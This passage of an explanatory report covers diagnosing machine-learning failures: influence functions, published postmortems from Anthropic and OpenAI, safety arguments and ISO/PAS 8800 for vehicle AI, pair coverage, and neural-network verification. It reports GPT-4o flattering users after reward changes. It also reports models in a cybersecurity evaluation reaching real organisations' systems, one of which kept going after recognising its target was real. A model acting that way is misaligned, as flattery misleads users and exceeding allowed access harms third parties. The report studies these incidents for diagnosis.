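Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example. The Hessian *H* describes the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far the weights would move after the removal. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* probably helped with *z′*.

In the four-point network, with only b adjustable, all of this reduces to ordinary numbers. At the minimum, b = 0, the slope of the loss is −0.269 for the example (1, 0) and −0.5 for the origin with a positive label. The curvature is 0.197. The formula estimates that leaving out (1, 0) would raise the loss at the origin by

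$$\frac{(-0.5)\times(-0.269)}{4 \times 0.197} \approx 0.17$$

Retraining without that example moves b to about −0.48 and raises the loss by 0.27. The estimate has the right sign but is more than a third too small. The formula assumes a small change, and removing one of four examples is a large one, so the estimate should be more accurate when removing one example in a million.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in large networks, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains. The quantity the formula is meant to estimate is unstable too, because retraining with different random choices can change the result as much as removing an example.

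The researchers tested the method by training pairs of language models. One model in each pair learned from a whole collection of text, and the other learned from the same collection with certain sentences removed, such as those containing words like "himself". If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", the removed sentences had taught it the pattern. The researchers then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact being tested, and how often they did depended on the task and the method. The models were fairly small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

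Some methods did worse in a second controlled test. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model further on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the researchers' documents. When one document taught each fact, an influence method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of them were among TRAK's top 50. The score of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

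BM25, an older search method that only matches words, did well throughout. The invented names helped it because they appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual training loss. When the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*. A token predicted with probability 0.99 therefore contributes very little to the gradient, even if it is the one that states the fact. Removing this factor and keeping only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100% in one setting. Removing the factor also helped on an existing test with real facts, though that is still far from showing which pages of a chatbot's vast training data led to a particular answer.

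Influence scores are most useful for choosing which examples to inspect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. Developers still need to change the suspected examples and retrain, at least on a small scale, before they conclude that the data caused the failure.

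### Bugs that made Claude's answers worse

Two companies have published unusually detailed accounts of why their chatbots' answers got worse. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the poor answers to three overlapping software bugs.

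One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. In early August it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. After a routine change in how the company distributed requests, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. An affected user's follow-up questions were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Another bug, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

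The third bug involved precision. Claude calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could then get different results for which token was most likely, and the program sometimes excluded that token from the choice. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate compiler bug. That bug made a fast method for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

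An investigator who only replayed prompts might have suspected a defective chip, because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The results also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. The engineers reduced the problem to a small program that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. That comparison alone could not rule out a hardware fault, since it changed both the chip and the compiled code. The failure's dependence on batch size and neighbouring operations made a compiler bug more likely, and Google's compiler team worked with Anthropic on a fix.

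Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. This was a sensible precaution for users, but it left the cause of any Sonnet 4 errors unconfirmed.

If a model's answers recover after developers reverse a software change and keep the weights the same, that can be good evidence that the software caused the failure. The developers then have no reason to look for the cause in the training data. In a notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that new software for running its models had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and that it had gone back to the earlier version of the software.

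### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the behaviour to several training changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

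The programs apparently did what their authors intended, so this is a data-driven cause in the training objective.

Going back to the previous model confirmed that the update was responsible, but it couldn't show which part. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change, and perhaps versions that left out two. OpenAI describes no such test in its account and calls its explanation an early assessment. The evidence that the user ratings in particular were responsible is therefore mostly circumstantial.

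In both cases, the companies' standard tests had missed the problem. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the bugs from Anthropic's evaluations. OpenAI's evaluations and its trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update.

### Two investigations from 2026

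OpenAI made a more precise comparison in its next published case, after its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI narrowed down the cause. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the others.

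The Nerdy personality's written instructions called for playful language, which could have been the whole explanation. The researchers compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets they examined, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with the words. During training, use of the words also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses with and without the Nerdy instructions.

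OpenAI concluded that the reward had caused the habit, and that reusing the model's own answers as training data could have spread it further. It removed the reward and filtered the data. Doing both at once was a reasonable repair, but it makes their separate effects hard to measure. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it had the habit too.

Anthropic had another set of software and configuration problems in the spring of 2026, this time in its programming agent, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes. In March, the company deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, with bad results. Later that month, a bug made the program discard Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn after a long pause, when it should have done so only once. The model then seemed forgetful and repetitive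 because it was not receiving the text it needed.

In April, after weeks of internal testing revealed no problem, the company added an instruction that limited the length of answers. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each, and found a 3% drop on one test. They didn't need to retrain the model to make this comparison.

Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the discarded-reasoning bug, which two unrelated experiments had made hard to reproduce inside the company. Some users were not satisfied with the explanation, including one quoted in Fortune (2026) who appreciated it but did not fully trust it. Outsiders can't repeat most of these diagnostic experiments because they lack the weights, the logs and the old versions of the software.

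### Failures with a joint cause

Changing one thing at a time works less well when several conditions produce a failure together. Testing every combination of possible corrections takes eight runs for three corrections and more than a million for 20. Weilbach and colleagues ignore combinations of causes in their method to save computation. They justify this partly by assuming that several root causes seldom occur at exactly the same moment.

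Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the conditions did occur together. The company had tested its models' ability to break into simulated computer systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, mostly mistaking these systems for part of the exercise.

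Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents, and accurate instructions might have prevented some of them. The models' behaviour also mattered, since one continued after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison between models.

The open connection and the false instruction occurred together because both came from a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, which fairly describes what allowed them to happen. But closing the connection would not change how a model behaves the next time it reaches a real system by mistake, so the developers have to correct the test environment and the training separately.

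## Organising development so that each cause has its own checks

Developers can make a later investigation much easier by checking each possible cause separately before release and keeping the results. For example, if they tested the training program and recorded which chips it ran on, investigators can compare those results with a later failure, such as a missed pedestrian. A 2018 paper by Cheng and colleagues proposes one way to organise such checks.

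### A safety argument with two assumptions

A *safety argument* explains why developers believe a system is safe and which evidence supports that belief. Cheng and colleagues draw theirs as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has four main kinds of element:

- A *goal* is a claim that the developers have to support, such as "the data cover all operating conditions".
- A *strategy* explains how they divide a goal into smaller goals.
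- An *assumption* is a statement that they accept without supporting it in the diagram.
- *Evidence*, which the notation calls a solution, is a test result, a proof or another record that supports a goal directly.

A reader starts at the top goal and follows each branch down until it reaches evidence. If a branch stops at a goal without evidence, the argument has a gap.

The top goal in the 2018 diagram is that the neural network functions correctly. Cheng and colleagues attach two assumptions to it: that no software fault appears and that no hardware fault appears. Their strategy is to ensure correctness in each phase of the product's life, which gives four smaller goals:

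| Phase | What the developers have to show | Evidence from the toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Labels are correct, and the data cover all operating scenarios | A coverage measure, with suggestions for the next picture |
| Training and validation | The network is right often enough in each scenario, for understandable reasons | Measures of which parts of a picture the network relies on |
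| Testing and generalisation | The network copes with known disturbances and keeps to any formal rules | Test scores, altered pictures and proofs |
| Operation | The system warns when a decision has no similar case in the training data | A monitor of the network's internal activity |

The assumptions simplify the work below the top goal. Someone checking whether the data include rainy nights doesn't also have to consider defective chips. But Cheng and colleagues say that the diagram may be incomplete. For example, they describe a tool for measuring coverage but none for checking labels.

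### Why the assumptions need arguments of their own

Software and hardware also produce the evidence in the lower part of the diagram. A script counts the pictures of each kind, and another program calculates the test score. Suppose the counting script treats every blank entry for the road surface as "wet". The developers might then believe they have thousands of pictures of wet roads when they have only a few. The evidence about the data would be false because the software assumption was false.

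Good results lower in the diagram can't confirm the assumptions either. Nakajima's faulty digit program produced a network with normal accuracy, and defective chips sometimes left the training loss unchanged.

Nobody can show that a large system contains no faults, so developers need to replace each assumption with a claim they can support. For hardware, they might claim that undetected faults change the car's detections less than once in a stated number of hours. They could support this claim with error-correcting memory, checksums and tests that deliberately flip bits. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 already requires evidence about individual components of the software in the car. Developers have to specify safety requirements for the software, verify its units and their integration, and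 test the finished program. The training program needs its own evidence, such as gradient checks and comparisons with a second implementation.

A 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, includes an example of how to do this within one argument. The example uses "assurance claim points", where developers attach a further argument for trusting an assumption, a strategy or a piece of evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* also describes *Assurance 2.0*, a method that requires developers to deal explicitly with *defeaters*, or reasons why the argument might be wrong. One defeater for the hardware assumption is that synthetic stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs in ByteDance's data centres. A developer whose only evidence is a passed stress test would have to answer that objection.

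### Covering pairs of driving conditions

To support the claim that the data cover all operating scenarios, developers first have to decide what counts as a scenario. Cheng and colleagues use five attributes in their example:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Cloudy, rainy, sunny |
| Time | Day, night |
| Lane | Inner, outer |
| Road shape | Straight, left bend, right bend |
| Surface | Dry, wet |

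These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The researchers took six photographs from a motorway near Munich, each showing a different combination, which together cover 6/72, or 8.3%. Covering every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of attributes grows. With 40 attributes of two values each, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

The toolbox therefore counts pairs of values from different attributes, such as "rainy" with "night". Weather and time form 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, while weather and road shape form 3 × 3 = 9. Adding up all ten ways of choosing two attributes gives

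$$6+6+9+6+4+6+4+6+4+6 = 57$$

Each of the six photographs contains ten pairs, but many are repeats, so together they cover 32 of the 57 pairs, or 56%. The toolbox then suggests a picture of a dry right bend from the inner lane on a cloudy night. Seven of its ten pairs are new, the most that one picture could add, and coverage rises to 39 pairs, or 68%. Developers can also exclude pairs that make no sense, such as "sunny" with "night".

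A pair coverage score of 100% is a weak guarantee because few pictures are needed to reach it. In this example, nine well-chosen pictures can cover all 57 pairs, leaving 63 of the 72 combinations without a picture. Nine pictures can also cover every pair for the 40 two-valued attributes, which have 1.1 trillion combinations.

Pair coverage can also miss a dangerous combination of three conditions. Suppose the data contain a straight road on a rainy night, a right bend on a rainy day, and a right bend on a cloudy night. Every pair from "rainy", "night" and "right bend" is present, but no picture shows a right bend on a rainy night. Developers could count groups of three instead, but they would need more pictures.

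Pair coverage doesn't account for conditions that the developers forgot to list. The weather values in the example don't include snow, so the data could reach 100% coverage without any pictures of snow. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* mentions a catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision, which might help developers find missing attributes. It also points out that the importance of an error varies with the surroundings. A misclassified pedestrian may matter most in a city by day, and a misclassified vehicle on a motorway at night, but pair coverage gives both situations the same weight.

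The score also doesn't show whether the labels are right, whether one picture of a pair is enough, or whether the network handles any of them correctly. It is most useful for deciding what to photograph next.

### How often the network has to be right

Developers also need a rule for deciding whether the trained network is good enough. Burton starts with a contract for each input *i*. The assumption A(*i*) holds if the input lies within the conditions the network must handle, and the guarantee G(*i*) holds if its output is safe enough. A contract for a pedestrian detector might require it to find every fully visible adult within 50 metres. Since nobody can check all possible inputs, Burton sets a minimum for the share of in-scope inputs on which the guarantee holds:

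$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\ \text{and}\ G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

Here P(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* on the road, so common inputs count more than rare ones. AC is the acceptance criterion, such as 99.9%.

The invented example below uses a mix of driving conditions from *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* and made-up failure rates:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Guarantee fails | Contribution to the total |
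|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Fine night | 30% | 0.05% | 0.015% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 0.10% | 0.020% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 0.50% | 0.050% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.089% |

If the guarantee must hold for at least 99.9% of inputs, up to 0.1% may fail, so the network passes. If rainy nights instead make up 15% of the inputs and fine days 35%, the share that fails rises to about 0.114%, and the same network no longer meets the requirement.

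Burton accepts that nobody can fully know P(*i*) for driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. In practice, developers count failures in a set of test pictures, which treats every picture as equally likely. If they tested the network above on equal numbers of pictures from the four conditions, they would measure a rate of 0.165%. Test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures can also mislead, because both may differ from real road conditions in the same way.

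Developers can meet the criterion by narrowing the assumption, without improving the network. If they exclude rainy nights, the failure rate in the example falls to about 0.043%. This can be sensible, but only if the car recognises rainy nights and doesn't use the function then.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, describes how such a restriction could fail. In its example, a function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A car on a similar road beside the motorway wrongly identifies the road as the motorway and offers the function. The driver accepts, and the car then leaves its lane and hits something.

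Their ISO 26262 analysis rates the severity, exposure and controllability of this event. The combined rating is too low for any of the standard's safety levels, partly because the driver remains responsible, so the component needs only ordinary quality management. Their ISO 21448 analysis requires further work because the event could cause injury and is not fully controllable. The example is constructed, and the researchers assume that the remaining risk is too high instead of measuring it. But it shows how a company that used only the ISO 26262 rating could skip the safety work on the component that checks whether A(*i*) holds.

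Because a measured failure rate leaves so much uncertainty, Burton wants developers to combine it with other evidence. They can test known weaknesses of the network, measure how many of its errors the rest of the system catches, and change the design where the results are too poor. If the network misses 1% of pedestrians and a radar check catches 95% of those misses, the car as a whole misses 0.05%. This holds only if the 95% applies to the conditions in which the network makes most of its mistakes. If heavy snow impairs both the network and the radar, the car will miss a larger share of pedestrians in heavy snow.

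### The work that ISO/PAS 8800 assigns to each cause

ISO/PAS 8800 turns this approach into a life cycle for AI in road vehicles, adapting ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its main tasks match different causes, as in this example for the pedestrian detector:

| Possible cause | Work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault or ordinary bug in the car | ISO 26262, adapted where necessary | Flip bits in memory; check the order of the colour channels |
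| Bug in the training program or its libraries | Build confidence in frameworks and tools | Compare two implementations |
| Gap or mistake in the data | Follow a data set life cycle | Require, collect and count pictures of snow |
| Unreliable generalisation | Analyse the network's insufficiencies | List the causes of missed pedestrians and a measure against each |
| Changed world | Monitor the system and respond | Collect errors involving new vehicles, then retrain |

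According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers other components, even those inside the AI system. A program that adjusts the brightness of camera images before the network receives them is therefore subject to ordinary software checks, unless it is itself an AI model.

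The data set life cycle resembles the development of ordinary software. Developers write requirements for the data, then design and build the data set. They verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, analyse its safety and maintain it after release. Verification would reveal that the data set has fewer pictures of snow than the requirements call for, but only validation or the safety analysis could reveal that nobody had thought to require any.

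Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise that developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it, and back. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, a developer can then trace the failure to the relevant safety requirement and on to the data that should have prepared the network for that case.

The requirements also have to be consistent. In the motorway example, Abbaspour and colleagues require the component to be right at least 99% of the time, to make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. The limit of one error is far stricter, so a test that confirmed only 99% accuracy would not show that the component meets it.

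ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how many pictures of snow are enough. Its introduction explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements, so developers have to build an argument for their own project. The document also leaves hazard analysis to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for each component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for level 3 cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

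No heading in ISO/PAS 8800 specifically mentions defective chips in the data centre where developers train the model. The closest heading covers work on frameworks and tools. A company that uses the document as a checklist should therefore explicitly make someone responsible for this cause of failure.

### The standards under revision

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue shows that ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026 and abandoned two preliminary projects for a replacement. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two new projects, which will both be full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements and the life cycle. ISO has only just started them, so developers still have to work with the 2024 document.

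The new scope mentions only "AI errors", while the current one lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The definitions in Part 1 will determine whether developers must still treat those causes separately.

The German standards institute, DIN, lists two companion projects that began on 2 June 2026: *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could help with the missing numbers, though DIN's entry doesn't include any yet.

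Outside the car industry, ISO and the IEC are preparing the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools that help develop safety functions. Developers will have to use it together with existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples. Voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

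### Who checks what

None of these documents fixes a single division of labour. A company developing the pedestrian detector might organise the work like this:

| Stage | Who | What they check | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety engineers and driving specialists | Conditions the car will meet, and how many misses in a row it can tolerate | The requirements and the reasons for them |
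| Data | Data team and independent annotators | Missing conditions, wrong labels, changes over time | Data version, coverage and disputed labels |
| Training program | Software engineers | Gradients, learning on a tiny data set, agreement with a second program | Code version and test results |
| Training run | Data centre engineers | Checksums and repeated calculations | Chips used, alarms and intermediate weights |
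| Trained model | A test team that did not choose the training data | Errors in each driving condition | Test pictures and results by condition |
| Installation | Vehicle engineers | Matching weights, and matching outputs in the car and on a reference computer | File fingerprint, compiler version and number format |
| Operation | Fleet engineers | New conditions, alarms and failures | Raw input, output, software version and device |

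Developers who test the trained model before testing the training program may mistake a bug for a gap in the data. Adding data could then reduce the errors without removing the bug, as it did for the straight line with the missing constant.

The test team needs its own data. If the same people choose the training and test data from the same collection, they can leave the same condition, such as snow, out of both, so testing would not reveal the gap. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* proposes treating the test data as the statement of what the network must do and the training data as part of its design. The paper also recommends recording the network's structure, training data, starting weights, learning rate and random seeds so that developers can repeat the training later.

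Small companies may not have seven separate teams. One person can do several of these jobs, but someone who did not write the program or select the data should review the results.

### Routing a failure back from the road

When a car fails in use, its developers may have to protect people before they know the cause. If it misses a pedestrian in snow, for example, they can switch the function off in snow across the fleet. One group should then preserve the evidence and run the replays described in the previous section. If each team investigates separately, the data team may collect new pictures while the software team changes the program, and nobody will know which repair worked.

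The results of the replays determine who receives the case:

| Finding | Who makes the repair | What else they have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Only one car makes the error with the released weights | Hardware engineers | Other cars with chips from the same batch |
| An independent program gives the right answer with the same weights | Vehicle software engineers | Every model that uses the faulty program |
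| The released weights differ from those saved after training | Release engineers | Other files made by the same export program |
| Retraining with audited code and sound chips removes the error | Training software or data centre engineers | Other models from the same program or chips |
| Only new or corrected data remove the error | Data team | Similar gaps, such as hail or slush |
| The requirements permit the dangerous output | Safety engineers | Other requirements based on the same reasoning |

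Skoglund and colleagues describe a similar step in the testing of AI systems. Depending on the root cause, developers may have to change the safety requirements, the data set, the model or the development process. If the model can't meet its requirements, perhaps because suitable data are too hard to find, the developers of the whole car have to restrict where it operates or add another sensor.

A case may need to go to more than one team. If the data contained no snow because the requirements didn't mention it, the data team can fix the current model, but the safety engineers have to correct the requirements.

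Finding a hardware fault or a software bug also means that one of the two assumptions at the top of the 2018 argument was false. The developers then have to find all the evidence that the faulty chip or program could have affected. For instance, a bug in the program that prepares images for the car might also have changed the test pictures and made the test scores unreliable.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers collect field data during operation, evaluate the risk and choose countermeasures. If they retrain the model, they have to validate it again and obtain a new approval before release. This takes time, but it is necessary because a network retrained to handle snow, for example, may have become worse at something else.

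### Evidence that these processes work

There is little direct evidence that organising development this way prevents failures. Cheng and colleagues report that a proprietary version of their toolbox helped improve a component for automated motorway driving at Audi, but they don't compare failure rates before and after the toolbox was used. Abbaspour and colleagues show that a wider analysis can identify a hazard that a narrower one would set aside, but their case is hypothetical.

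Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE apply the standards to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. An error could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a fire. Their design adds a simple monitor without AI, which checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Engineers can assign some of the safety requirements to the monitor because they know how to develop such components. The monitor fully relieves the network of those requirements only if it can handle every way the network fails. The case shows that assessors can divide the work between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but it doesn't show that doing so makes batteries safer.

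In 2022, Burton concluded that research had not led to a convincing consensus on whether systems based on machine learning could meet modern safety requirements. He blamed a division between safety engineers and machine learning researchers. The engineers had described processes and arguments but had not defined in detail what evidence they needed, while the researchers had improved individual properties of models without showing that this would make a whole system acceptably safe.

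ISO/PAS 8800 has since given developers a common list of tasks, but practical difficulties remain. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments, for paying less attention to operation than to development. The paper also warns that argument templates which engineers fill in by hand may not scale to large systems with many learned components.

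A company could test its process by planting known faults in a trial project. It might remove all pictures of snow from the training data, put a sign error in the export program and make one chip occasionally return wrong results. It could then count how many faults each team found, how long they took, and how often a case went to the wrong team. The trial would cover only faults that the organisers had thought of, but it would be better evidence of whether the process works than a complete set of documents.

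### Causes that cross team boundaries

Dividing the work creates a risk that each team will approve its own part and nobody will notice that the parts fail together. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain why this could happen, although they don't discuss separate teams. Engineers traditionally studied how a fault in one component spread through a system. In a complex system, interactions can produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the individual parts, which makes the causes of failures harder to determine. Uncertainty about the training data also combines with uncertainty about how the network generalises, and the two are hard to separate.

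In an invented example, a car's tracking program can keep a pedestrian on its list for six pictures without a new detection. The software team allows the computer to drop up to four pictures in a row when it is busy, and the data team allows the network to miss a pedestrian in up to four pictures in a row. Each limit looks safe on its own. But if the computer drops four pictures and the network misses the pedestrian in the next four, the program goes eight pictures without a detection and removes the pedestrian from its list.

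The two events may also occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Falling snow adds fine detail to pictures, which makes them harder to compress. The larger files could slow the computer down while the snow makes the network less reliable.

The weakness also appears if the company adds up separate failure probabilities. Let H, S and D be the events that the hardware, the software or the trained model breaks its own limit. Let J be a failure that occurs while all of them stay within their limits. The probability of a failure F then satisfies

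$$P(F) \le P(H) + P(S) + P(D) + P(J)$$

The separate teams can estimate H, S and D, but only a test of the whole system can reveal J. In the example, eight pictures without a detection belong to J, so the failure would be missing from all three teams' figures.

The Anthropic security incidents described earlier had causes that spanned two organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner could each have checked their own part without noticing that the instructions didn't match the open internet connection.

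Separate checks are still useful because they make individual causes much easier to find. But developers need to add requirements that apply across teams, such as a limit of six consecutive pictures without a detection, whatever the cause. They also need to test difficult conditions together, for example by overloading the computer while it processes pictures of snow. Pair coverage could help them choose these tests if it includes attributes such as processor load, number format and camera age alongside the weather. It would still miss some failures that need three conditions at once.

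## Testing, proving and monitoring what the network has learned

The 2018 safety argument requires evidence about the trained network, before release and in operation. Developers can gather it with perturbation tests, formal proofs and activation monitors. The four-point networks, which give different outputs at the origin, are a useful test case for all three methods.

### Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, developers alter a picture in a way that should not change its label and measure how far the network's confidence falls. If the network gives the correct label *y* a probability of $p(y \mid x)$ for the original picture *x*, and the altered picture is *x′*, the drop is

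$$p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')$$

In the traffic-sign example from Cheng and colleagues, random noise cut the network's confidence from 100% to 16.6%. Their toolbox can apply each kind of alteration to a set of pictures and report the average and largest drop in confidence. Developers need both figures because the average can hide a large drop on a few pictures.

A drop in confidence matters only if it affects what the system does. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues from NASA and Boeing, therefore tests a complete steering system for taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. A network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the wing, and a simple controller steers it along the runway's centre line. The researchers varied the camera's brightness and contrast over runs of 1,500 images, and with some settings the aircraft ran off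 the runway onto the grass. They also covered a small part of the picture with a black square to imitate dirt on the lens. The square had little effect in most positions, but near the horizon or the front wheel it caused large steering errors.

The time of day also mattered. The training images were taken at nine in the morning, and most runs succeeded until about one in the afternoon, when part of the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway and the success rate fell sharply. Developers who list only weather and road conditions could easily overlook a shadow from the aircraft itself.

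Perturbation tests can reveal errors only near the pictures they start from. In the four-point networks, shifting each coordinate of a training example by less than 0.25 never changes the sign of the output, whether b is −0.5 or +0.5. Both networks would pass such a test, so it would not reveal that they disagree at the origin.

A deliberate search for errors usually finds more of them than adding random noise does. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three traffic-sign networks. The organisers chose three photographs for each network and set five limits on how much each pixel could change, giving 45 cases. In 43 of them, one tool found an altered photograph that the network misclassified. Nine photographs are too few to estimate how often the networks fail, but the result suggests that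 passing a noise test is weak evidence of robustness.

### Proving a property for every input in a range

A formal proof can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody would think to test. Developers first have to state exactly what must hold. Cheng and colleagues' highway network, which picks the vehicle for the cruise control to follow, must never choose an empty slot. When eight vehicles are in view, the developers give the analysis tool:

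- the smallest and largest permitted value of each input;
- the condition that slots 9 and 10 are empty;
- the forbidden result, which is a choice of slot 9 or 10.

The tool then tries to show that no input that meets the first two conditions produces the forbidden result. If it succeeds, the property holds wherever the eight vehicles are within the permitted ranges.

This guarantee is limited, because a network that always chose slot 1 would satisfy the property even when the car directly ahead was in slot 5. A stronger proof would need a formal rule for choosing the right vehicle. Nobody knows a comparable rule for pedestrian detection. For image networks, researchers therefore usually prove the weaker property that the answer stays the same for every small change to a picture with a known label.

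*Interval analysis* is one way to prove such a property. It replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates the range of possible results. Take the four-point network with b = −0.5 and a square box around (1, 0), where the output should be positive:

| Quantity | Box half-width 0.1 | Box half-width 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| y | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
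| ReLU(x) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(y) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| ReLU(−y) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Calculated lower bound on the output | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| True minimum output | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For the smaller box, the lower bound is 0.9 + 0 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, which proves the output is positive everywhere in the box. For the larger box, the bound is 0.8 + 0 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. The output is still positive throughout that box, but the method can't prove it.

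The bound is too low because interval analysis allows ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) to be 0.2 at the same time, although at least one of them is always zero. A method is *sound* if it never proves a false property, and *complete* if it can settle every case. Simple interval analysis is sound in exact arithmetic but not complete.

Splitting the larger box at y = 0 solves the problem here. In each half, one of the two units is zero throughout, so the lower bound rises to 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. Many current tools use this idea, called *branch and bound*, but the number of cases can double with every unit they have to split, reaching 2³⁰⁰ for 300 units. Cheng and colleagues' toolbox can also record limits on the sums and differences of pairs of values. A limit of 0.2 on the sum of ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) would give the true minimum without splitting.

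For a box of half-width 0.1 around the origin, interval analysis also proves that the output is at most −0.3 if b = −0.5, and at least 0.3 if b = +0.5. Both proofs are correct, but the developers need a written requirement to decide which network is wrong. If the requirement is a positive output near the origin, the first proof shows that the network with b = −0.5 violates it everywhere in the box.

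### How large a network the tools can handle

Teams in the yearly verification competition run their tools on the same problems with the same time limits. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. In 2025, the winner was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. Kaulen and colleagues give these results for it:

| Networks | Number of weights | Problems solved |
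|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance for aircraft) | 13,000 | 100% |
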